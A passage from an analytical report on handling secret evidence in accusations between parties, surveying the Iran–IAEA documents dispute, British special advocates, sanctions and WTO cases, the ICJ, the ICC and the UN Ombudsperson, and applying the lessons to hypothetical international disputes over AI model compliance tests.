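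Most of the other results would have depended on Iran's word. Iran controls its own registers, so its statement that a letter wasn't in them would convince nobody who already suspected it of lying. Baute's discovery about Niger's foreign minister was persuasive because anyone could look up when the minister had left office. Washington might also have been unable to meet Iran's demand for originals, even if the documents were genuine. If an informant had copied files from an Iranian computer, any originals would have been in Iran.

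Giving Iran copies would have revealed more about the source, but it is hard to say how much. Iran had seen slides and held a list of the documents, so its security services could already ask who had had access to them. A full copy might also have shown a person's handwriting, an unusual draft or hidden data about a particular computer. The suppliers could have retyped the papers to remove these clues, but experts use the same clues to judge whether a document is genuine. A possible compromise was to release only the papers whose contents Iran had already seen on slides, together with those showing the links between the projects.

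Iran would almost certainly have rejected the finding even if it had received copies of the documents. If it had run a weapons programme, it already knew they were substantially true and had reason to keep denying the programme. The prospect of sanctions relief probably led Iran to open workshops and answer questions in 2015, since the road map did not give it the copies it had demanded. Third states would have gained more from disclosure, because they would have heard specific objections from Iran and could have asked the IAEA to answer them, rather than hearing a general claim of forgery for seven years.

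### Who had to prove what

Iran asked in its 2008 note how anyone could accuse a state without authentic documents and then expect it to prove its innocence. The complaint was fair as far as authenticity was concerned, because the suppliers had the files and the forensic results, while Iran's specialists had three days to view projected slides. The suppliers and the IAEA should therefore have had to show that the documents were genuine.

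Iran's complaint about not receiving copies of the papers was fair, but Iran used it to avoid questions that it could have answered without them. It was much better placed to answer questions about its own workshops, staff and purchases than about the papers. Even without a copy of a drawing, it could have let inspectors into a workshop that had been named to it, yet it refused such visits until 2015. It could also have explained earlier why it wanted fast detonators.

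Withholding the copies also made Iran's failure to prove forgery less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that an innocent state would find a decisive error 70% of the time if it had full copies, but only 20% of the time after three days of viewing slides. A guilty state would find none, because the documents would be genuine. If a third state initially considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and the accused finds no error, the chance of guilt rises to about 77% if the accused had copies, but only to about 56% if it saw only slides.

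In a dispute over an AI model, B can say which version it released and which scaffolds its engineers tried without seeing A's tasks. To let B challenge the tasks, an international agency that relies on A's test should get A's written consent to disclose the tasks and records before it promises B anything. The agreement should state whether B may read them, copy them or run its model on them. Permission to run the model matters most, because engineers who only read a task on a slide may spot a misleading instruction but can't find out whether their model solves it.

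## Giving the accused a summary and an advocate: rules from national courts

Iran had three days to view projected slides and received no copies. National courts have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s, though the accused there is usually a person or a company. A government may want to deport a terrorism suspect, confine him or freeze his money without showing him the intelligence behind its decision. Courts have responded by combining a gist of the secret evidence with a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party.

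### Inside a closed hearing

The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, describes the British procedure. Suppose a man sues the British government, claiming that its spies helped a foreign state to imprison him. The government says that its defence depends on intelligence and asks the court to allow a closed procedure. The judge must be satisfied that the normal rules would force someone to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The court decides later, item by item, what stays secret.

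The attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. The advocate can talk freely with the man and his ordinary lawyers until the government hands over the secret material. After that, the man can still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs the court's permission to ask him a question, and the government sees the proposed question and may object. Some cases have two special advocates, so that one can read the material while the other keeps talking to the man. The two may not discuss the material at that stage.

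The advocate then tries to get more of the material released. He lists the passages he thinks his client could safely see, the government replies, and they often agree on a gist. The judge rules on whatever they can't agree on. If the judge refuses permission to withhold an item, the government can still keep it secret, but the judge can stop the government from relying on it or make it concede the point. Ouseley found no case in which the government had kept an item back after losing such a ruling.

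The man and his lawyers attend the open parts of the trial but not the closed parts, where the special advocate cross-examines witnesses and may call evidence. The judge then writes an open judgment, with the result and as much of the reasoning as is safe, and puts the rest in a closed judgment for the government and the special advocate. The government has five days to object to the draft open judgment. The man may therefore learn that he has lost without learning why. His special advocate needs permission even to advise him on an appeal that depends on the secret material, and the court doesn't routinely grant it.

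### How Britain came to require a gist

In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom Britain wanted to deport to India. The court accepted that secret evidence might be unavoidable, but pointed to Canada, where it said a security-cleared lawyer questioned the state's witnesses in the absence of the person concerned. Britain adopted this model in 1997 for a new tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission. Parliament later extended it to foreign suspects detained without trial after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2005 to control orders, some of which came close to house arrest.

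Eleven of the former detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court held that a special advocate can't usefully help a client who doesn't know enough to instruct him. The court's example of a sufficient allegation was that the man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could give an alibi or explain why he was there without knowing who had reported him.

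Four months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), known as AF (No 3), nine judges of the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders. They held that the person under the order must receive enough information about the allegations to give effective instructions on them, though the government may still withhold the details and sources of its evidence. If the open case consists only of general assertions, and the decision rests solely or to a decisive degree on secret material, the hearing is unfair, however strong that material is.

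Judges disagreed most about those last words. A majority of the Court of Appeal had thought that a hearing could be fair without a gist if the judge was sure that nothing the suspect said would have changed the result. Lord Hoffmann still preferred that view and followed Strasbourg only because Britain was bound to. He wrote that evidence that seems irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually isn't refuted. Stephen Sedley, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, had said it was "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing one side. Hoffmann may be right about evidence that the other party has had a chance to answer, but he couldn't know how often suspects who never had that chance would have given a good answer.

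Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, agreed with Hoffmann that experienced judges could often tell when disclosure would make no difference. He still supported a fixed rule, because the government needed to show only reasonable suspicion, which can rest on an innocent act that the suspect could have explained. He also thought the suspect and his family would understandably resent an unexplained punishment, and that the public should not have to take justice on trust.

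The rule led the government to revoke the control orders on AF and another of the three men rather than tell them more. But Lady Hale had said in an earlier case that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they had first thought.

### Where the gist rule stops

Lord Phillips confined the rule to cases where the person risks consequences about as severe as a control order. British courts also apply it to asset freezes. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to apply it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, because he stood to lose his job, not his liberty. The rule does not cover deportation appeals either, because the European Court of Human Rights does not treat deportation as a decision about a person's civil rights.

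Former Guantánamo prisoners, among them Bisher Al Rawi, sued the British government for damages over its alleged part in their mistreatment. The High Court ruled that a closed procedure could be lawful in such a claim, according to WLR Daily's *Al Rawi and others v Security Service and others* (2009). The Supreme Court held in 2011 that only Parliament could introduce one, and Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Before the Act, the government could ask the court to exclude secret material, so that neither side could use it. Ministers complained that this forced them to settle claims they might have won.

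The courts have commonly held that the gist rule does not apply when the excluded person is the one who sued. A man who says British spies had him tortured may therefore learn less about the secret evidence than a man the Home Office confines to his house. JUSTICE, a legal charity, calls the procedure inherently unfair. Ouseley's terms of reference covered how it worked, but not whether Britain should have it.

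By this reasoning, a compliance finding that leads to sanctions would require a gist, because the consequences resemble those of an asset freeze. A gist might not be required if the accused state only lost an invitation to a research exchange.

### Outcomes, and the advocates' complaints

Between June 2013 and June 2018 the government and other parties applied 54 times to use the closed procedure under the 2013 Act, 35 times in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted most applications and never revoked a permission. None of the damages claims on Ouseley's list went to a full trial in which the government defended itself, although allowing such trials was a main purpose of the Act. Many ended in confidential settlements, often after the judge had ruled on what the government must disclose but before it had disclosed anything. These figures can't show how often a special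 advocate changed a result. The timing of the settlements suggests rulings on disclosure mattered, but Ouseley warned that outsiders don't know why the parties settled.

Secret evidence sometimes helps the excluded side. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms sales to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Ouseley concluded that the group could not have won without the closed material, because the court would otherwise have presumed that ministers had acted properly. An accused state might similarly benefit if A's secret records included runs in which the model did badly.

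The special advocates were much less satisfied than Ouseley. They complained of too few support staff, too little training and long delays, and they had no searchable database of earlier closed judgments. They also wanted to take part in settlement talks, since the client's own lawyers have to advise him on an offer without knowing how strong the secret case is. The Law Gazette reported that 25 of them, including 16 senior barristers, told the attorney general in April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the defects.

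In *Closed material procedure* (2024), the UK government promised better training, a database and formal recognition of a confidential channel between advocates and the people they represent. It refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that they generally concern open matters and take place in rooms unsuitable for secret discussion. Angus McCullough, who had been a special advocate in AF (No 3), was unimpressed, and pointed out in *Washed-up* (2024) that Parliament had required the review as soon as practicable after June 2018 and the government's reply came almost six years later.

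The advocates' more serious difficulty is that they need permission to question their client once they have read the secret evidence. Ouseley, as a judge in 2008, wrote that they could test whether evidence was reliable and consistent and could suggest innocent explanations, but could not supply facts that only the client knew. An advocate for B who read A's 120 tasks might notice that 12 of them were versions of the same weakness. He probably wouldn't notice that A's scaffold gave the model instructions in a format the model handled badly. One of B's engineers could see that in minutes, but the advocate would not know to ask and would need permission to do so.

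### Canada and the United States

The European Court of Human Rights had cited Canada as a model, but by 2007 Canadian judges reviewing deportations on security grounds were hearing the secret evidence with no special advocate present. That year, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down this procedure in the case of Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal. Parliament added special advocates in 2008.

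The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the new system in 2014 in the case of Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian. It required the government to keep the person reasonably informed of the case against him throughout. If the government can't do that without endangering security, it has to withdraw the evidence, even if its case then fails. The court also told judges to be generous in letting advocates speak to the client after reading the secret material. But it allowed summaries of intercepted conversations as evidence even though the Canadian intelligence service had destroyed the recordings. A tester that kept only the scores from its runs would be asking B to accept similar evidence.

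American criminal courts go further than those of either country. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them replace a secret document with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge may accept the substitute only if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself. If the judge refuses and the attorney general still blocks disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges. The judge can instead drop some of the charges, strike out a witness's testimony or decide the disputed point against the government. Congress wrote the law mainly because defendants, some of them former spies, were threatening to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the case.

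This approach would suit an AI test quite well, because a score can still exceed the limit after some tasks are dropped. If ten of A's 120 tasks were too hazardous to show B and A had no acceptable substitutes, A could drop them. Even if the model had solved all ten, it would still have 58 successes out of 110, three successes over the 50% limit. The finding would be weaker, but B could examine all the evidence for it.

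### Sanctions, a wind farm and TikTok

Disputes over sanctions are closer to compliance findings. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms in Britain from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, which it accused of financing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The Court of Appeal applied the gist rule and held that the Treasury had to tell the bank enough for it to refute the allegations where possible, not merely deny them.

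When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the Treasury persuaded the judges to hold a closed hearing on a secret part of the first judge's ruling. They found nothing in it that affected their decision. They quashed the order because the Treasury had singled out one bank without good reason and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The court did not decide that the bank was innocent.

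The European Union froze the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian maker of electrical equipment, alleging that it had installed equipment at the enrichment plant near Qom, which Iran had kept secret until 2009. The EU's Council, where its member governments sit, said that the evidence came from confidential sources and did not show it even to the judges. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2013 that the Council could withhold the evidence, but that the judges would then decide only on what they had seen. They had seen only an unsupported allegation, so the sanctions were annulled.

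A few months earlier the same court had ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. It held that EU judges had to check that evidence supported at least one of the stated reasons. Some of the reasons were detailed enough for Kadi to answer, and he did, but the EU authorities produced no evidence to contradict him. So even when the accused gets a good summary, the authorities still need proof. A court victory doesn't always end the sanctions permanently, either. In 2015 the EU reimposed them on another Iranian bank, Bank Tejarat, on new grounds, within months of its victory.

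American judges have given companies less protection. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy training area in Oregon. The order followed a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that examines foreign purchases. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president acted, but not to see the classified evidence.

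The US government filed classified evidence when the video app TikTok challenged a 2024 law requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban. TikTok objected that it couldn't answer evidence it couldn't see. The appeals court and then the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered the classified evidence.

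Courts in the TikTok and Bank Mellat cases thus found that they didn't need the secret evidence a government had urged them to consider. A compliance finding may sometimes need such evidence. The TikTok judges had to decide whether Congress had good enough reasons to act against a risk, not whether TikTok had broken a promise, which would have required proof of what it had done.

### The MH17 trial

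A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. The US embassy in Ukraine said the United States had seen a missile hit the airliner, but it declined to provide images, citing national security. Russia denied involvement. Dutch prosecutors charged four men, and during the trial the judges approved a request that the prosecution ask the United States again for the satellite data, according to Courthouse News.

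In November 2022 the judges said they had no doubt that a Buk missile fired from a field in separatist territory had hit the plane. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) lists photographs of a smoke trail, intercepted telephone calls, phone-mast data, pictures of the launcher arriving and leaving, satellite images and the statements of a protected witness. The satellite images showed the field with apparent traces of a fire, according to NL Times' *Court* (2022), so they did not show a missile in flight. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone had fabricated so much material.

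That argument resembles the IAEA's defence of the alleged studies documents, but it is stronger here because prosecutors had shown much of the evidence in open court, and defence lawyers could attack it item by item. The judges convicted three men in their absence and acquitted Oleg Pulatov, the only one who had sent lawyers. The acquittal gives some reason to believe that the court weighed the evidence against each man separately.

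Russia kept denying responsibility despite the open evidence. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible for the deaths and for the added suffering that its denials and obstruction caused the victims' relatives, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). The open evidence allowed a court to reach a verdict that didn't depend on trusting the United States.

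### What a developer can see under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a procedure for testing a company's AI model and penalizing the company if the model is found at fault. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026.

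The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code, and to the systems that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logging during the test, so that a tester who has to use the developer's service need not reveal the held-out tasks to the developer. The developer may object to an appointed expert who lacks independence.

If the Commission is considering a fine, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings, and only then can the developer see the file. The developer gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. The outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it hires can see the documents on the file without redactions once the Commission has their names, though the Commission can make exceptions. They must not pass on the contents or use them for anything else. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in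 no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

These outside experts are in a better position than British special advocates. The developer chooses and pays them, and the regulation bars them from revealing what they have read but not from talking to their client. An expert who suspected a fault in the scaffold could ask the developer's engineers how the model normally receives its instructions, although a careless question might give away the task. Within a week of getting access, the expert could also ask the Commission for a version of a document that the developer is allowed to see.

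The regulation leaves two gaps in a developer's access to the file. First, it doesn't state whether the file includes the Commission's own test tasks. Developers can't see the Commission's confidential information and internal documents, so the Commission could argue that the tasks are exempt, while a developer could reply that it can't answer the finding without them. Second, the Commission can order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a provisional finding before it has opened proceedings. The regulation gives the developer no access to the file at that stage. CCIA Europe, an industry association, had asked for significant changes to the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

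A Chinese company that offers its model in Europe has these rights too, but no part of this procedure would apply if the United States or the EU accused the Chinese government of breaking an agreement on AI.

### When the accused is a state

The special advocate is the hardest part to transfer to disputes between states. In Britain the accusing government appoints the advocate, and those who accept this do so because barristers have a reputation for independence and judges are watching. If state A accused state B, B would have little reason to trust a lawyer whom A had appointed and cleared. A would have as little reason to trust B's lawyer, because B's intelligence service could question him when he went home. Britain can imprison an advocate who leaks there, but A couldn't punish a leak that happened in B.

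Giving a gist to a state is also riskier than giving one to an individual. A man told that he visited a certain camp in a certain month may guess who reported him, but B's security service can search a ministry's entry records and question everyone who was on duty. An allegation that gives a place and dates, as in the Strasbourg court's example of a fair one, could be enough to identify an informant inside a government laboratory.

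This matters less for an AI test, which often involves no informant. A can describe how it ran the test in far more detail than any control order suspect receives. B can also make better use of such a gist than a suspect can, because its engineers can rerun their own tests with the settings A describes.

The gist rule works because a court can quash the order, and the American statute works because a judge can dismiss the charge. B has no such judge, and nobody can make A withdraw a finding unless the agreement provides for it. The two states could agree in advance that a task counts towards the score only if B has received a sufficient gist of it or an acceptable substitute, with a neutral body to settle disputes. Without such a clause, third states could do as the EU judges did in the Fulmen case, and let A keep its secrets but base their votes only on what A has shown them. This would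 sometimes let a guilty state escape, but A would know that before deciding what to withhold.

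## Letting judges or a neutral official see the evidence: international practice

No national judge could make State A withdraw its finding against State B, but international courts have decided disputes in which one government kept evidence from another. The government withholding evidence was sometimes the accuser and sometimes the accused. Both could happen in a dispute over AI, because A would hold the 120 tasks and B might hold the only copy of the model. A court in this position needs a safe way to read the material. If a government refuses to produce it, the court must also decide whether to draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the evidence would have hurt that government's case.

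### Naval orders in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, killing dozens of sailors. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. Albania complained in turn that Britain had violated its sovereignty by sending warships through its waters on a political mission, with orders to observe its coastal defences.

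Albania's best evidence was a report in which the commander of *Volage* wrote that "the most was made" of the chance to study Albanian defences at close range. The report mentioned a set of orders labelled XCU. The International Court of Justice asked for them, but Britain's representative pleaded naval secrecy and the British witnesses declined to answer questions about them, so neither the judges nor Albania saw them. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and did not open fire even after two of them hit mines. The judges cleared Britain over the October passage by 14 votes to two.

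The judges were asking whether the ships had passed through harmlessly, so they could reasonably rely on what the ships did. But they also repeated the British representative's assurance that the orders covered only what to do if Albania opened fire. Britain was withholding the orders, so nobody could check that assurance.

The Court was readier to draw inferences against Albania. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, so the Court sent experts to find out whether Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. On a moonless night, observers at a coastal monastery clearly saw and heard a blacked-out motor ship. The judges concluded, by 11 votes to five, that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible for the explosions. This inference rested on an experiment that experts from both countries had watched, so it was much easier to defend than a guess about a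 missing document.

Britain had recovered its own evidence by sweeping the strait for mines in November 1946, against Albania's express wishes. It argued that the mines might otherwise disappear. The Court called this "the manifestation of a policy of force" and ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, but the judges still used what the sweep had found. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government that stole a model's weights to test them might be able to use the test results but still be held responsible for the theft.

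Albania refused for more than 40 years to pay the £843,947 in compensation that the Court had awarded. The two countries settled in 1992, when Britain agreed to release Albanian gold that the wartime Allies had recovered from Germany.

### Serbia's redacted minutes

Bosnia accused Serbia at the ICJ of committing genocide during the war of the 1990s, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The case depended partly on how far Serbia's leaders had controlled those forces. The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body in charge of the Yugoslav army, might have shown this. Serbia had given the minutes to a different UN court, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had agreed to keep some passages secret. The tribunal's judges and prosecutors could read the whole text, but Bosnia's lawyers and the ICJ's judges had only a redacted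 version.

Bosnia's team asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce the full minutes. The Court refused, saying it already had enough evidence, according to Bosnia's legal representative, Sakib Softic, in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* The Court's 2007 judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, cleared Serbia of committing genocide but found that it had failed to prevent the killings at Srebrenica and had failed to punish them, since it had not arrested the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić.

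In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, the Court's vice-president wrote that it should have required unedited copies of the minutes and, if Serbia refused, allowed "a more liberal recourse to inference". Another judge, in an opinion also published by the International Court of Justice (2007), criticised the majority for not using its powers to obtain evidence.

Their criticism about the request is persuasive. A court that finds for the accuser can fairly say it has enough evidence without the missing papers, but this Court decided that Bosnia had not proved Serbia's control, and the missing passages might have contained the proof. It is harder to say whether the Court should have drawn an inference from the redactions, because it required fully conclusive evidence for a charge as grave as genocide, and the redactions alone couldn't have supplied it. The Serbian website Peščanik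 reports that many people believe the full minutes would have changed the result, but the judges who decided the case had not read them.

Serbia complied with part of the ruling four years later, when it arrested Mladić in May 2011 and sent him to the war crimes tribunal.

### How much a refusal proves

A refusal to show evidence counts against a government only if an innocent government would have been less likely to refuse than a guilty one. Navies routinely keep their orders secret, so Britain's refusal to produce its naval orders in the Corfu Channel case was weak evidence that they were damaging.

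In a hypothetical case, a judge initially thinks a document is equally likely to be damaging or harmless. Governments withhold 90% of damaging documents. If they also withhold 60% of harmless ones because they have no safe way to show them, a refusal should raise the judge's estimate that the document is damaging only from 50% to 60%. If the court has a secure reading room, and governments therefore withhold only 10% of harmless documents but still 90% of damaging ones, a refusal should raise the estimate to 90%.

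Secure procedures help a court even when a government declines to use them. The ICJ had no such procedures in 1949. The World Trade Organization (WTO) developed some from the 1990s, mostly to protect companies' secrets.

### Canada's aircraft loans

In the late 1990s, Brazil and Canada each accused the other of subsidising exports of regional jets. One dispute concerned a loan by Canada's Export Development Corporation to help an American airline, ASA, acquire Canadian aircraft. Brazil had to show that the loan was on better than market terms. Canada refused to reveal the loan's terms, first to Brazil and then to the WTO panel hearing the case.

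Canada gave two reasons. It said Brazil had to make a convincing case before the panel could ask for the information. It also said the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate, although Canada had proposed those rules itself and the panel had made only one change, at Brazil's request.

The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, rejected both reasons in its 1999 report. It held that a panel can ask a government for information at any stage, that the government has a duty to answer, and that the panel may draw inferences if it doesn't. It called Canada's second reason "less than persuasive", since Canada had asked the Appellate Body to adopt the same rules for the appeal. It also explained that a panel drawing an adverse inference treats the refusal as one more fact and asks what all the facts together make likely, rather than punishing the government.

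Brazil still lost on this point. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil hadn't shown that the loan was on better terms than the market offered. The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" otherwise but that the panel had not abused its discretion. So Canada faced no penalty for breaking its duty to answer. The Appellate Body told future panels to warn governments during a case that refusing to answer may count against them, which is fairer than surprising them with the inference in the judgment.

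Brazil also argued that Canada hadn't properly complied with other parts of the ruling, but it lost that argument too, in the WTO's *Canada* (2000). Brazil then made a second complaint about loans and asked the new panel to seek information from Canada. Canada objected that the request was premature, according to a submission published by its government. In 2002 the panel found that several of the loans were illegal subsidies. Canada did not withdraw them, and WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate with trade measures worth up to about $248 million, which Brazil never used.

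### Steel beams and evidence the exporters never saw

The accused government held the evidence in the aircraft case, but in a dispute over steel, the body that issued the finding held it, as A would hold its test tasks. Thailand had investigated whether Polish companies were dumping H-beams (steel girders) by selling them at unfairly low prices. It concluded that the imports had injured its industry and imposed a duty. In June 1997 the Polish exporters asked Thailand for some of the facts behind the finding, and Thailand refused because it considered them confidential. It did not give those facts to a WTO panel until March 2000.

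In a case against Thailand, a WTO panel ruled that a finding of injury must rest on facts and reasoning that the exporters could find in documents open to them. The Appellate Body reversed this in a 2001 report. It held that the WTO requirements of "positive evidence" and an objective examination concern the quality of the evidence, regardless of who has seen it. Thailand could therefore use secret facts, and the panel could read them when checking the finding.

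The Appellate Body added that other articles of the same agreement require disclosure. One gives exporters a full opportunity to defend their interests and requires the investigating government to tell them the essential facts before it decides. Another requires a public explanation of the decision. Poland got no ruling on whether Thailand had met these duties, because it had worded one claim too vaguely and had not made the other. Poland still won the case because the panel had found, from the disclosed documents alone, that Thailand had not properly examined the state of its industry. Thailand told the WTO in December 2001 that it had complied.

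If an AI agreement requires only "reliable evidence" of a breach, A's finding could be valid even if B had seen none of the tasks. B would need a separate right to disclosure, with a stated consequence if A ignores it.

The WTO agreement on dumping also requires something like a gist. A company may submit figures in confidence if it shows good cause, but it must normally provide a summary detailed enough to give other parties a reasonable understanding of them. If it says it can't summarise them, it has to explain why. When China challenged European Union duties on steel fasteners, the Appellate Body held in 2011 that the EU had wrongly accepted confidential answers from two producers without adequate summaries.

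China then objected that the EU was still hiding information about the products of Pooja Forge, an Indian manufacturer whose prices the EU had used for comparison. In the second appeal, decided in January 2016, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had accepted the company's request for confidentiality without properly assessing whether there was good cause for it. The EU abolished the duties a few weeks later. An AI agreement could similarly require A to justify secrecy for each task, so that the whole test is not treated as confidential by default.

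### Reading rooms for aircraft secrets

The United States and the European Union accused each other for years of illegally subsidising Boeing and Airbus. Their evidence included aircraft prices, production costs and loan terms, which each manufacturer especially wanted to keep from the other. The WTO panels needed this information, and each government's lawyers needed it to answer the other side's case, so the panels adopted strict rules for reading it.

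A panel on tax breaks for Boeing adopted one such set of rules in January 2016, which appears in the WTO's *United States*. The rules divide secret material into business confidential information, whose release could harm the company it came from, and highly sensitive business information, whose release could cause "exceptional harm". A government puts the first kind in bold square brackets and the second in double ones. It must use the first label with restraint and the second with "the utmost restraint". If the other side objects to an ordinary confidential label, the panel decides. If the panel rejects the label, the government that submitted the information can release it or withdraw it from the case.

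In outline, a panel then handles the most sensitive material as follows:

1. Each government names the officials and outside advisers who may read it, and the other side can object to a name. People who work for a competing manufacturer do not qualify.
2. The government that owns the material supplies it in electronic form, on a computer with no network connection.
3. The computer stays in a locked room, where the approved readers view the files on screen. They may take limited notes but may not copy the files or send them anywhere.
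4. The panel discusses the material in a closed session, with everyone else out of the room.
5. The panel removes the secret figures from its public report. When the case ends, everyone returns or destroys what they hold.

In the WTO disputes over Airbus and Boeing, judges and both governments' lawyers could read the same evidence, while Boeing's engineers could not read Airbus's files. A government's adviser could return to the room where the evidence was kept, compare the figures with other evidence and draft a reply. Iran's officials had far less time and help when the IAEA showed them slides.

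These rules still depend on trust, because a panel can exclude an adviser from a case but can't prosecute one. WTO documents record that in 2013, during the Airbus case, the EU complained that the United States had gained unauthorised access to its secret information, and the panel had to rule on the complaint. The rules were also designed for figures, which an economist can assess by reading. In an AI dispute, B's engineers would want to run the model on A's tasks, so the reading room would need computers powerful enough to do that.

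The procedure in the aircraft cases was more impressive than the outcome. Neither side could plausibly say it had lost because of evidence its lawyers had not seen. But both lost on some points, both kept enough of their subsidies to face authorised retaliation, and in 2021 they agreed to suspend their tariffs.

### Evidence received under a promise of secrecy

In the WTO cases, the government that held the secrets could decide to show them. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, had to deal in its first trial with secrets that belonged to somebody else. The accused was Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader in eastern Congo charged with using child soldiers.

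The court's statute lets prosecutors accept documents on condition that they keep them secret and use them only to find other evidence. Lubanga's prosecutors had accepted a great deal of material this way, much of it from the United Nations. It included more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence, which prosecutors normally have to hand over. The organisations that had supplied these documents would not let prosecutors show them to Lubanga's lawyers or, in most cases, to the judges.

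On 13 June 2008 the judges halted the case before the trial began. They could not tell whether the secret documents mattered without reading them, and they would not take the prosecutor's word. They also ordered Lubanga's release, although he stayed in custody while the prosecutor appealed. The appeals judges confirmed the halt in October. The suppliers then allowed the trial judges to read all the documents, and the judges lifted the halt in November. They could then decide which documents the defence needed in full and when a summary or another substitute would do. The trial opened in January 2009, and in 2012 the judges convicted Lubanga and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

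The suppliers became more flexible within five months, once their insistence on secrecy could have led to the accused's release. The governments that supplied the alleged studies documents in the Iranian case faced no such pressure, because the IAEA's inquiry continued whether or not they loosened their terms. The ICC judges had demanded only to see everything themselves. The same modest condition would be useful in an AI dispute where an intelligence agency or a private company wrote some of A's test tasks. If A accepts the tasks under a promise of secrecy, it should make sure from the start that the promise allows a neutral judge to read them.

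### The Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list

The UN Security Council freezes the assets of people it links to al-Qaida and bans them from travelling. For years those people could not ask anyone independent to review the secret reasons for their listing. After European judges ruled that Europe could not enforce such listings without protecting basic rights, the Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from the list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first Ombudsperson, from 2010 to 2015.

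A listed person starts the procedure by sending the Ombudsperson a petition. The Ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from governments, then puts the case to the petitioner, usually in person, and hears the reply. The Ombudsperson then reports to the Security Council committee that manages the list on whether there is enough information now to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, which is a lower standard than a criminal court would use.

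Governments have no legal duty to show the Ombudsperson classified material. Prost therefore negotiated arrangements with individual governments that let her read it on condition that she not pass it on. By the early 2020s nearly twenty governments, most of them European, had agreed to such arrangements. The United States had not, although it had proposed many of the names on the list. It could still share material case by case. The petitioner never sees the classified evidence and depends on the Ombudsperson to ask the right questions about it, much as an excluded party in Britain depends on a special advocate. But the Ombudsperson can keep talking to the petitioner after reading the evidence.

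Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee vote to keep the name, or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. By the early 2020s neither step had reversed a recommendation. Listed people and organisations had by then filed about a hundred petitions. Roughly two-thirds of those decided had succeeded, removing some 60 people and 28 companies or other bodies from the list. They included Yassin Kadi, who came off the list in October 2012, nine months before EU judges ruled for him.

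These figures don't show that two-thirds of the listings were wrong from the start, because the Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified today, and some petitioners had cut old ties. People with good cases were also more likely to apply. Still, governments that had refused for years to remove names did remove them once an outsider had looked at the evidence.

Such a post can also be fragile. The office stood empty for almost a year from August 2017, which left petitioners with nobody to complete their cases. It covers only one of the Security Council's sanctions lists, and people on the others have no comparable official.

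### What an AI agreement would have to create

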